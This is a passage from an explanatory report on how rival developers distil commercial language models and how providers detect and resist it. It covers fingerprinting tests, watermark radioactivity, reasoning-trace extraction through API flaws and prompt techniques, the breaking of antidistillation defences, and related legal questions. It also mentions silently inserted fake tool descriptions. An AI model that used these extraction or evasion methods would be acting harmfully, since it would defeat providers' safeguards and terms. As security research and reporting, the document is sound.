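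For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, R1 ranked first by a wide margin. The reference was QwQ's preview version from November 2024, two months before R1 came out, so the dates are consistent with training on R1's outputs in between. This is the most convincing of the three results because the reference was so close to the model under test. Such training would not breach DeepSeek's terms, which allow people to train on R1's outputs.

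For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top, although DeepSeek has denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The reference model was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is much smaller and older, so the comparison reflects everything DeepSeek changed between the two models, including its web data.

The third model was GPT-OSS. OpenAI's only older open model was GPT-2 XL, from 2019. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, which, taken at face value, would mean that OpenAI had distilled DeepSeek's model. Rawat and colleagues consider this conclusion highly uncertain without a suitable reference. The same caution should apply, to a lesser degree, to the result for R1.

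They also found a more specific sign of o1 and its successor o3, which use unusual typographical characters more often than other models. The test gives the suspected model o1's answers twice, once with these characters intact and once with codes in their place. If the model was trained on o1's answers, the originals should be relatively more predictable to it. The gap in predictability was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four models that the researchers had trained on o1's answers, and at most 0.037 for nine controls. Three of the controls, all from Google's Gemma 3 family, still had statistically significant gaps. R1's gap was 0.937, about 13 times the largest gap among the four trained models. Because this value is so far outside the tested range, it may reflect the distant reference model as much as any influence from o1.

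### Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8

The most discussed test of this kind concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from commercial models through a flaw that the providers have since fixed. In an appendix, they used this reasoning to look for signs that recent open-weight models had learned from Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

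The first experiment used 30 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, half of them in science and mathematics. The researchers placed the first 1% of Opus's reasoning at the start of Kimi K3's reasoning and let Kimi K3 continue from there. That 1% was usually four to ten tokens, such as "This is a known" or "We have a curve". They then measured how many words and short phrases Kimi K3's visible answer shared with the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer.

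For each problem, they generated batches of 1, 10, 50 and 100 answers, took the highest overlap in each batch and averaged the four values. They did the same with Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, as a control. As a further check, they gave Kimi K3 and Inkling the openings of each other's reasoning.

| Model | Opening taken from | Questions | Overlap without opening | Overlap with opening |
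|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Science | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Science | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | Science | 0.337 | 0.359 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | Other | 0.263 | 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | Science | 0.411 | 0.414 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | Other | 0.306 | 0.320 |

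In the last four rows, overlap is measured against the answers of whichever model supplied the opening. Kimi K3's answers became more similar to Opus's on 29 of the 30 problems. Only the two increases for Kimi K3 with Opus's opening remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for eight comparisons.

In one geometry problem, Opus began its answer with the heading "Setting Up Coordinates". Kimi K3 normally began with a plain sentence about placing the points on a line, but after the four tokens "This is a known", it produced the same heading as Opus and then much the same layout.

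Without the opening, Kimi K3's answers resembled Opus's less than Inkling's did, so a simple comparison of answers would have pointed to the wrong model. The opening seems to switch Kimi K3 from its usual clipped style to a second style closer to Claude's. The open question is where it learned that second style.

Inkling is an imperfect control because, according to Fortune (2026), Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, to generate some of Inkling's early post-training data. Even so, Inkling evidently did not pick up the same response to Opus's opening. A single control also cannot show how rare the response is among models that never learned from Claude.

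The second experiment measured the probability each open model assigned to the commercial models' exact words. If a model assigns probability p to a stretch of text, the chance of producing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so reproducing it takes roughly 1/p attempts. Panfilov and colleagues calculated this for stretches of 16 tokens.

None of the models had memorised the hidden reasoning. Kimi K3 came closest, but would have needed about 10¹⁰ attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of Opus's reasoning. Three models needed fewer attempts to reproduce text from the visible answers. Given Opus's complete reasoning, Kimi K3 needed about 10⁵ attempts to reproduce part of Opus's answer, GLM-5.2 about 10⁷, and the older Kimi K2.6 about 10⁹. Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed more than 10¹⁴.

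These differences look less extreme per token. Needing 10⁵ attempts to produce 16 tokens corresponds to a typical probability of about 49% per token, and needing 10¹⁴ corresponds to about 13%. Kimi K3 was much better at predicting Claude's wording but was not reproducing it word for word.

One result did not depend on an opening from another model. On ten competition problems, Kimi K3, after its own reasoning, needed about 100 attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of GPT-5.6 Sol's answer. No other model did so within 10⁸ attempts. Ten problems is a small sample, and answers to competition problems tend to follow a standard form, but every model faced the same problems.

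GLM-5.2 featured most in the third experiment, which examined reasoning style. Six open models solved 90 competition problems, mostly in programming, with and without the first four words of another model's reasoning. A classifier tried to distinguish their reasoning from Opus's. Its score, the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random pair of texts correctly, so 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

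With Opus's opening, GLM-5.2's score against Opus fell from 0.99 to 0.94, and Kimi K3's fell from 0.99 to 0.97. With GPT-5.6 Sol's opening, Kimi K3's score against Sol fell from 0.97 to 0.93. Lengthening the openings to 16 words lowered GLM-5.2's score against Opus to 0.92 and Kimi K3's score against Sol to 0.89. The other four models stayed at 0.98 or above against both Opus and Sol. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were still easy to tell from the commercial models.

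Panfilov and colleagues also listed the 40 most characteristic words and phrases of each model's reasoning. GLM-5.2's list shared no entries with Opus's at first, but shared 15 when the researchers supplied Opus's opening. Kimi K3's overlap with Opus rose from zero to 12 in the same test. Many of the shared entries were variations of "hmm let me reconsider", so a single habit could account for several. Kimi K3 shared 12 entries with Sol, including "perhaps" and "likely", without any opening being supplied.

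The opening also made both models reason more briefly, as Opus does. GLM-5.2's median fell from 17,600 tokens to 7,800 and Kimi K3's from 5,700 to 2,500. Part of this effect was not specific to Claude, because an opening from Kimi K2.5 also shortened their reasoning, to 10,100 and 3,500 tokens respectively. The Kimi K2.5 opening even moved Kimi K3's style slightly towards Opus's, from 0.99 to 0.96, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Kimi K3 was responding to something only Claude would write.

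The researchers also measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text on average. GLM-5.2's perplexity on its own reasoning was closest to its perplexity on reasoning from four consecutive Anthropic releases. But most of the models had higher perplexity on their own reasoning than on other models' reasoning, so low perplexity is a poor guide to where a model's habits came from.

Panfilov and colleagues wrote that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". They used a small set of problems, their copies of the hidden reasoning may contain errors, and they accessed the open models through hosting companies whose settings they could not control. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the researchers, told The Stack that "there's no proof, we just observed interesting model behavior", though he added that the behaviour was consistent with distillation.

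Moonshot and Z.ai do not appear to have replied publicly to the study. The nearest thing is an earlier response by Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, to the White House's accusation that the company had used Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Xia pointed out that Fable had come out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that developing a leading model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

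The timing is a good argument against Moonshot having built the whole model from Fable's outputs. It is a weaker argument against late fine-tuning, since training on a modest set of collected answers can take only hours. It is also irrelevant to Opus 4.8, the Claude model in the study.

The study is evidence that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 learned from text written by Claude, and that Kimi K3 also learned from text written by OpenAI's models. The strength of that evidence depends on how many unrelated models would respond in the same way, and a handful of comparison models is too few to tell. Some were also easy comparisons, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, which dates from August 2025 and could not have learned from Opus 4.8.

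### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can avoid much of this uncertainty by marking its model's outputs in advance. In a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens at every step, and the provider makes the model choose green ones slightly more often, which readers don't notice. Someone with the key can count the green tokens and compare the total with what chance would produce.

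Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a student model can inherit a watermarked model's preference for green tokens, an effect they called radioactivity. They fine-tuned a student on instructions and answers from a watermarked model, then tested it for that preference. They could detect the training with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

If half of all tokens are green, the test statistic for N tokens, of which G are green, is

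z = (G − N/2) / (√N / 2)

Suppose 51.5% of a student's tokens are green. Over 1,000 tokens, that gives z = 0.95 and a p-value of about 0.17, which chance could easily explain. Over 10,000 tokens, it gives z = 3 and a p-value of about 0.001. Over 100,000 tokens, z would be about 9.5, which would effectively rule out chance. The tester has to count each repeated phrase only once, because 50 uses of the same green phrase are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

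A major advantage of a watermark test over a style test is that its false positive rate is known. An unrelated model would favour the tokens selected by a secret random key only by chance, however similar its training data or style, so the provider does not need a collection of clean models for comparison.

But the watermark has to be in place before the competitor collects the answers, and it works poorly on short outputs such as grades, which leave the model little choice of words. It can also be removed after a student model inherits it. In 2025 Leyi Pan and colleagues eliminated an inherited watermark both by paraphrasing the training text in a way that targeted the watermark and by counteracting the preference in the finished student. The second method preserved more of what the student had learned. Watermark tests also require control of the teacher model, as Rawat and colleagues note,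 so an outsider cannot run one without the provider's help.

Finding a watermark is strong evidence that the student model learned from marked text, but not finding one is only weak evidence that it didn't, at least if the developer had the skill to remove the watermark.

### What a positive result is worth

If a test makes mistakes, the chance that a positive result is right depends on how common distillation is among the models tested. Suppose that 20% of suspect models were trained on a particular model's outputs, and that a test detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 1,000 suspects, the test would correctly flag 180 of the 200 that were trained on the outputs and wrongly flag 80 of the 800 that were not. Of the 260 positive results, 180 would be right, or about 69%.

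The general formula is

P(distilled | positive) = s b / (s b + f (1 − b))

where b is the share of suspects that distilled (the base rate), s is the test's detection rate and f is its false positive rate. If only 5% of suspects had distilled, the same test would be right about 32% of the time when it gave a positive result. An investigator who tests every model on a download site is closer to this case than one who tests a single company after finding suspicious accounts.

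Rawat and colleagues got worse results for unfamiliar teachers than those in the example. They detected 13 of 19 students (68%) and reported a wrong teacher in 5 of 19 cases (26%). With a base rate of 20%, a positive result would be right about 39% of the time. Their better result, with no false reports in 19 cases, does not prove that the false positive rate is near zero. A test with a 10% false positive rate would produce no false positives in 19 independent cases about 14% of the time.

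A second test can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes. In the first example, a second positive result from an equally good test would raise the probability from 69% to 95% if the two tests' errors were unrelated. The errors of two writing-style tests rarely are, since a model that resembles Claude because of its web data will probably mislead both. It is better to combine a style test with account records, which are not affected by the model's web data.

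### Shared data and purchased conversations

Shared public data can make it look as if one model was trained on another's outputs when it wasn't. Sun and colleagues found that a classifier could distinguish two models fine-tuned from different sources with 96.5% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, after they trained base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations. An investigator who saw only the finished models might have concluded that one had learned from the other.

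This explanation also applies to hidden reasoning, though less easily. Providers including Anthropic used to return their models' reasoning as readable text, which users could publish. If Opus 4.8 reasons in much the same style as its predecessors, a model trained on their published reasoning could resemble Opus 4.8 without being trained on its reasoning. A resemblance to habits that first appeared in Opus 4.8 would be harder to explain this way, but Panfilov and colleagues did not separate those habits from the ones it shares with earlier models.

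If a developer trains on transcripts bought from a reseller, a positive test correctly shows that the developer trained on another model's outputs, but not that it opened an account or queried the model itself. The same is true if a contractor passes off a chatbot's answers as human work, though the developer may then not know what it trained on.

Watermarks could separate some of these cases. If a provider used a different key for each group of accounts, a student that favoured one group's green tokens must have learned, directly or indirectly, from answers sent to that group. If the provider had already linked that group's accounts to one company, text scattered across the web would be an unlikely source. A reseller could still have collected the answers and sold them to the developer, and only purchase records or a witness would show what the developer knew about where the text came from.

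## What providers do to prevent copying through their services

Tests of a finished model come too late to stop copying, so providers also try to keep competitors from collecting answers and to make any answers they do collect less useful for training.

### Identity checks and regional limits

A provider can start by refusing to open an account. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It has also tightened checks on applicants to its programmes for education, start-ups and security research, because fraudsters had exploited those programmes most often. If an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require the holder to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail.

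These checks keep out companies that obey the rules, but they do much less against professional resellers with false documents and stolen cards. A stolen API key is even harder to detect, because it belongs to a real customer who has already passed the checks. In one cybercrime case that Anthropic investigated, the thieves used a stolen key for about three weeks. Many people can also use a single account. Another investigation, into virus research, led to an account that a reseller was sharing among more than a dozen unrelated customers.

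Bans mainly make access more expensive. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from an American think tank, describes a Chinese reseller called CloseAI that lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

Regional limits also shut out people in China who only want help with their own work. Elsewhere, a customer who connects through a privacy service may have to send identity documents to a provider that has mistaken them for a reseller. If a small business has built its product on the provider's model, a wrongful ban could take the product offline.

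### Telling copying from heavy use

Once an account is open, the provider can examine the requests sent from it. CNAS sorts the available evidence into four kinds: the content of the prompts, the identity of the account holder, the network the requests come from, and how the account is used over time.

A single prompt is rarely enough to show that a customer is copying a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, lists common methods of unauthorised distillation and notes that each also has harmless uses. For example, a company testing its customer-service chatbot might ask Claude to grade 50,000 replies and explain each grade. A competitor might send identical requests and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The provider cannot tell the two apart because it cannot see how either company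 uses the answers.

Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic says the main signs are a massive volume of requests on a few subjects, highly repetitive prompts, and a focus on the skills most valuable for training. It runs classifiers to detect attempts to draw out a model's reasoning and other tools to detect coordination between accounts. When it is confident that requests belong to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation before acting, so that it can remove the whole group, but the delay may give the organisation more time to collect answers.

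Neither of Anthropic's two reports on distillation gives an error rate for these systems, so outsiders cannot tell how many campaigns the systems miss or how many honest customers they flag. Even a low false positive rate could affect many people. Suppose 5,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to copiers, and its system flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of the rest. It would flag 4,500 copiers and 9,950 honest customers. An identity check is a more reasonable response to a flag than an immediate ban, because most of the people flagged can clear themselves.

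### Limits on volume and subject

Most APIs limit how many requests an account can send in a given period. This stops someone from collecting a large dataset quickly through one account, but a campaign can divide its requests among thousands of accounts. Anthropic found almost 300,000 requests that Moonshot had relayed through 5,380 accounts over ten days. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, less than many people send in an hour.

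A useful dataset can also be small. According to rud.is (2026), a blog, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treats distillation as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and gains a real improvement in high-risk skills such as coding or cyberattacks. Someone with 5,000 accounts would need only two transcripts from each. The s1 team needed only 1,000 examples. A per-account limit low enough to prevent this would be unacceptable to ordinary customers, since a single coding agent can send hundreds of requests a day. Volume limits are useful mainly when a provider has already linked a group of accounts and can apply one limit to all of them.

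A provider can instead refuse requests about particular subjects. Anthropic put strict cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 to prevent misuse. It reports that Z.ai tried to collect Fable's answers on this subject, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to collecting answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. The safeguards also affect security professionals, who may ask the same questions for legitimate reasons.

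### Hiding and summarising reasoning

Many providers hide a model's reasoning trace and return only the answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning. This withholds some of the most useful training text, as the experiments with GPT-5.4 mini showed.

Competitors have tried to make models write out the hidden text, and they need only one technique that works. Anthropic reports that one developer sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Nearly all failed, but the developer then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

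Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot also exploited the way its API carried hidden reasoning from one turn of a conversation to the next. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before the model's reasoning. This blocks a common way of extracting that reasoning but also restricts honest developers who edit earlier messages to shorten a long conversation.

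Summaries reveal a good deal even when the full reasoning trace is hidden. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) used a weak model to write approximate reasoning from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They trained student models on this text and then with reinforcement learning. For the Claude and GPT models, they also had the real traces, and after reinforcement learning, students trained on the approximations did about as well as students trained on the real traces.

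Approximate reasoning can be good enough because the collected reasoning only has to get the student started, and reinforcement learning then improves on it. A model that never solves a problem has no success to learn from, but one that solves it in 2% of attempts has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, and training can then make that success more common. These experiments covered only mathematics and used students with at most 3 billion weights, so the effect could be different for large coding agents.

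Providers have a commercial reason to hide a model's reasoning, because a full trace gives competitors, at little cost, something that was expensive to develop. Hiding the trace at least forces competitors to do extra work. Summaries can also leave out passwords and API keys that the model has memorised and might repeat while reasoning.

The argument against hiding reasoning traces is that customers and outside researchers lose evidence about how the model reached its answer. A company that uses a model to review contracts may be unable to see that the model misread a clause. Researchers who study whether models deceive their users have to rely on the provider's account of reasoning they cannot read. A trace can omit things that influenced the answer, but it often shows mistakes and intentions that the answer does not.

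Hiding reasoning traces also makes unauthorised distillation harder to prove, since the test by Rawat and colleagues could not identify R1 from its final answers alone. The provider can still run such a test privately, but outsiders cannot repeat it.

If a student model learns nearly as much from summaries as from full traces, hiding the traces protects a provider less than it appears to, and outsiders still lose the evidence the traces contain. Providers could reduce that loss by giving full traces to a few vetted researchers under contract, which would add little to the risk of copying.

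### Antidistillation sampling

Providers can also show the reasoning but alter it so that a student model learns less from it. The best-known method, from *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), changes how the teacher model chooses each token. It favours tokens that are still fairly likely but would make a student worse if it trained on them.

The provider does not know which model a competitor will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. Let θ be the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ) its loss on a set of test problems. If the proxy takes one small training step of size η towards token x, its loss changes by

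Δ(x) = ℓ(θ + η ∇ log p(x; θ)) − ℓ(θ)

Here p(x; θ) is the probability the proxy assigns to x, and ∇ log p(x; θ) is the direction of change in the proxy's weights that raises that probability fastest. A positive Δ means learning the token harms the proxy.

Calculating this directly would require a training step and a full set of test problems for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a word. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They calculate once the direction g in which the proxy's loss rises fastest, then make a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved a tiny distance ε in that direction. The copy is slightly worse at the test problems. For each token, they compare the two versions:

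D(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, learning that token would push a student towards the worse copy. For small steps, D(x) is proportional to Δ(x), which the provider can calculate for the whole vocabulary by running each version once.

The teacher then chooses its next token with probability proportional to

exp( log p_T(x) / τ + λ D(x) )

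where p_T(x) is the teacher's original probability, τ is the temperature (a setting that makes choices more or less random) and λ is the strength of the defence. Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "thus" 0.4. If D is −1 for "so" and +1 for "thus", a λ of 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 0.36 and 0.64. The sentence still makes sense, but the teacher now prefers the word that is worse for a student.

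Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight teacher that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. At a setting where the teacher still solved 70% of the test problems, students trained on its output did worse than they would have without that training. Raising the temperature could harm students as much, but only by reducing the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

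The altered reasoning may also be of little use to customers. In one published example, the teacher's reasoning on a problem about a painter's sales consisted of stray words such as "fiber" and a statement that it could not help with sales calculations, but its answer was correct. A milder setting, which left the teacher with 82% accuracy, produced reasoning on another problem that was readable apart from an odd reference to "Stingy Betty".

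### Whether altered outputs keep working

In the original experiment, the student model, which stood in for a competitor, trained on every answer as it arrived. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) used the same three models but let the student give more weight to examples that seemed useful and less to those full of nonsense. It also tested product of experts, a defence that needs less computation. This defence mixes the probabilities of the teacher, the provider's model, with those of a weaker model, so the teacher less often writes things the weaker model would not. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems).

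| Test and defence | Teacher | Student using all examples equally | Student weighting examples | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

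On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by about five points, and the more careful student's by about the same amount. Honest customers would therefore get roughly 40% more wrong answers and wait almost three times as long for each answer. Allouah and colleagues also had a language model rate how easily a reader could check each step of the reasoning, and compared some of its ratings with a person's. By this measure, antidistillation sampling damaged the reasoning more than product of experts did.

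*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that even basic clean-up of the collected text restored much of the student model's accuracy. At the three weakest settings tested, doubling the queries restored almost all of it. A provider cannot easily forbid the extra queries, because honest customers who get a wrong answer will also ask again.

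The defence also became weaker when the API let customers write the first word of the model's answer. Anthropic has removed that option from its recent models, but DeepSeek's API still offers it. Libon and colleagues therefore argue that a claim that a defence works means little without details of how many queries and prompts the competitor has and what the API lets it do.

Reinforcement learning weakens the defence further. Javaheri and colleagues trained a small student model on a teacher model's answers, altered at three strengths that reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three harmed the student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up with one trained on unaltered answers, and outperformed a model never trained on the teacher's answers. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher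 performed too badly to sell.

Other defences of this kind have similar weaknesses. *DistillGuard* (2026) compares several and describes its results as upper limits on protection, because it tested them only against competitors who did not try to get round them. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing the style of the teacher's reasoning, and reports that the changes still harmed student models after a paraphrasing program had rewritten the text. This is encouraging, but paraphrasing is a weaker test than further reinforcement learning.

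Providers already use some methods that add misleading material to exchanges with their models. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code showing that the API could silently add descriptions of nonexistent tools. A competitor that saved the exchanges would collect the false descriptions along with the real answers.

### What one provider cannot see

These defences work best on traffic that reaches the developer directly, but companies also sell their models through cloud platforms. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' prompts or answers with the model's developer. Businesses value that promise because their prompts may contain confidential documents, but it may also prevent Anthropic from seeing a copying campaign run through Bedrock. Amazon can see such a campaign but has less reason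 to look for it, because its business does not depend on any one model staying ahead of its competitors.

Routing services such as OpenRouter create a different gap. They give customers one connection to many companies' models and forward each request using the service's own credentials, so the model's provider can see which service sent the request but not which customer. They can also split a copying campaign across providers. If a competitor spreads 400,000 requests evenly across four providers, each sees only 100,000. OpenRouter offers a setting that limits requests to models whose developers allow distillation, but customers choose whether to turn it on. Similar software is free to download, and if a competitor runs its own copy, no outside company has records of who sent what.

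Resellers can hide a customer's identity and location and mix its requests with other people's, but the provider can still see the prompts because the model has to process them to answer. Prompts are little help in detecting copying when they come from ordinary users. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, so the prompts would have looked like ordinary use.

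The trade in saved conversations is even harder to detect because the buyer doesn't need an account. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that people used to access Claude.

Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of setting up a reseller through a shell company to collect conversations. It notes that the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. This is suggestive, but any reseller serving customers in China might focus on models those customers cannot buy directly.

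### Sharing information between competitors

Providers can fill some of these gaps by comparing records. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms. If OpenAI finds a network of false accounts, for example, Google can check whether the same network is using Gemini.

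Anthropic describes what it shares only as "technical indicators". CNAS recommends exchanging details of suspicious accounts, their network addresses, patterns of behaviour, and hashes of prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and two companies can compare hashes to find out whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. But changing one letter of a prompt completely changes an ordinary hash, and distillation campaigns often send many variations of one prompt. The companies would need hashes that stay similar when the text does, and these can reveal more about what customers wrote.

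American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, which makes the companies cautious about sharing information. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what the law allowed. The article argues that exchanging narrow security information would probably be lawful, since courts would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. But lawyers would have to assess each case, which is slow when a reseller can replace its accounts within hours.

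In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a precedent in cybersecurity by saying that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that the information was technical and limited, and did not include prices. Congress added legal protection in a 2015 law that was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation, and CNAS recommended the same in June.

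The comparison with cybersecurity is imperfect because malware has few legitimate uses, while a suspicious account may belong to an honest customer or a lawful competitor. If providers shared lists of suspects and acted on them automatically, a mistake by one could cut a customer off from all the leading models. A start-up building its own model could lose access the same way, which would help established companies whether or not they intended it. Sharing technical evidence and letting each company decide for itself would reduce that danger.

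Privacy law may also limit what providers can share with each other. The Stored Communications Act restricts what they can disclose about customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but CNAS considers it unsettled whether the exception covers regular sharing across the industry. CNAS suggests official guidance that would allow companies to share signals without the content of prompts.

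Wider membership in the Frontier Model Forum would help too. xAI was not a member in June 2026, and CNAS recommended admitting routing services as well, for this purpose only. These services hold the records that connect a request to a customer, and they have a reason to cooperate because they depend on American developers for the models they offer.

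## Sanctions, export controls and legal claims

A provider that finds a competitor training on its model's outputs can sue or ask its government to act. The United States has no statute written for distillation, so a provider has to base its claim on laws written for other kinds of dispute.

### Contract

In the hypothetical dispute between Alder and Birch, Alder would have to prove that Birch accepted its terms, that Birch broke them by training a competing model on the answers, and that Alder lost something as a result. Birch's accounts would help prove that it accepted the terms. The evidence that it trained on the answers is mostly on Birch's own computers. A court can order Birch to produce that evidence, but only if the court has jurisdiction over Birch and the case lasts long enough to reach that stage.

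The third point requires an estimate of how much Birch's model gained from Alder's answers. If the answers account for only two of the thirteen points by which the model improved, Alder must persuade the court that it lost customers because of those two points. Alder could avoid some of this difficulty by asking the court to order Birch to stop, instead of asking for damages.

A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If Birch bought saved conversations from a reseller, Alder could sue the reseller for breach of contract but would need a different claim against Birch, such as that Birch knowingly induced the breach.

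Copyright law may limit what a contract can forbid. In May 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the social network X's claims against Bright Data, a company that copied public posts from the site, partly because X was trying to use its terms to control material whose copyright belonged to its users. A distiller could make a similar argument about a model's answers, but the argument would be weaker than Bright Data's if the distiller had opened accounts and paid for the answers.

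### Trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner must show that somebody acquired the information by improper means, or disclosed or used it without permission. Improper acquisition is enough for liability even without proof of use, but damages depend on the owner's loss or the defendant's gain.

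The main thing to prove in a case of stolen weights is access, but in a distillation case it is hard to say what the secret was, because providers show their models' answers to every customer. The Act also does not treat reverse engineering as improper. However, a federal appeals court ruled in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) that collecting information anyone could look up might still be misappropriation. The defendants had used a program to take more than 40 million insurance quotes from a public website. No single quote was secret, but the court thought that taking enough of them could amount to taking the secret database behind them.

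A provider could argue that 13 million answers reveal a model in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the quotes were entries in the database, and a model's answers are not pieces of its weights. Hidden reasoning is a better basis for a claim, since providers withhold it and a competitor has to use deceptive prompts to get it.

### Computer access and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, or obtaining information from parts of it that are off limits. A company that sues must usually also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which the cost of investigating thousands of accounts would easily exceed. The company does not have to prove that the intruder trained a model on the information.

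A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would depend on whether the access was unauthorised. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that a person who is allowed to view information does not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. A legitimate customer who trains a model on another model's answers, in breach of the terms of service, is therefore probably not liable under the Act. The case against somebody who returns after a ban is stronger. In 2016 a federal appeals court found Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its connection.

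CNAS argues that using false credentials may also be wire fraud, and that handling payments for them may be money laundering. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that fraud does not require an intent to cause financial loss. This weakens one defence a distiller could argue, that the provider lost nothing because the distiller paid for every answer.

Finding the operators can be harder than proving the offence. CNAS cites a civil case that Microsoft brought in December 2024 against people who resold stolen access to OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. The buyers used the access to make sexual images of people without their consent. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

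### Copyright and the charge of hypocrisy

A copyright claim requires ownership of a protected work and copying of its original expression. A provider that sues over its model's answers may be unable to show that it owns a protected work. US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and the US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing a prompt alone generally does not make someone the author of the output. Providers' terms also often give customers whatever rights exist in the answers.

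Chinese law may protect AI outputs more readily, but in favour of the user rather than the provider. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an image made with an AI model and held that the copyright belonged to the user, who had chosen the prompts and settings. By that reasoning, a distiller that wrote the prompts might own the copyright in the answers.

Even if a provider such as Anthropic owned the copyright in its model's answers, a Chinese developer that trained on them could claim fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Fair use is also American developers' main defence for training on other people's books and articles. A judge accepted this defence for books that Anthropic had bought, but not for the pirated copies it kept.

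The usual reply is that providers object to false identities and broken agreements, which fair use does not excuse. This answers the legal point better than the moral one, because website owners make similar complaints about American developers. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had breached Reddit's terms by collecting users' posts and had continued after saying it had stopped. Anthropic disputed the claims. To be consistent, a developer that asks courts to enforce its terms of service must accept that other companies' terms bind it too.

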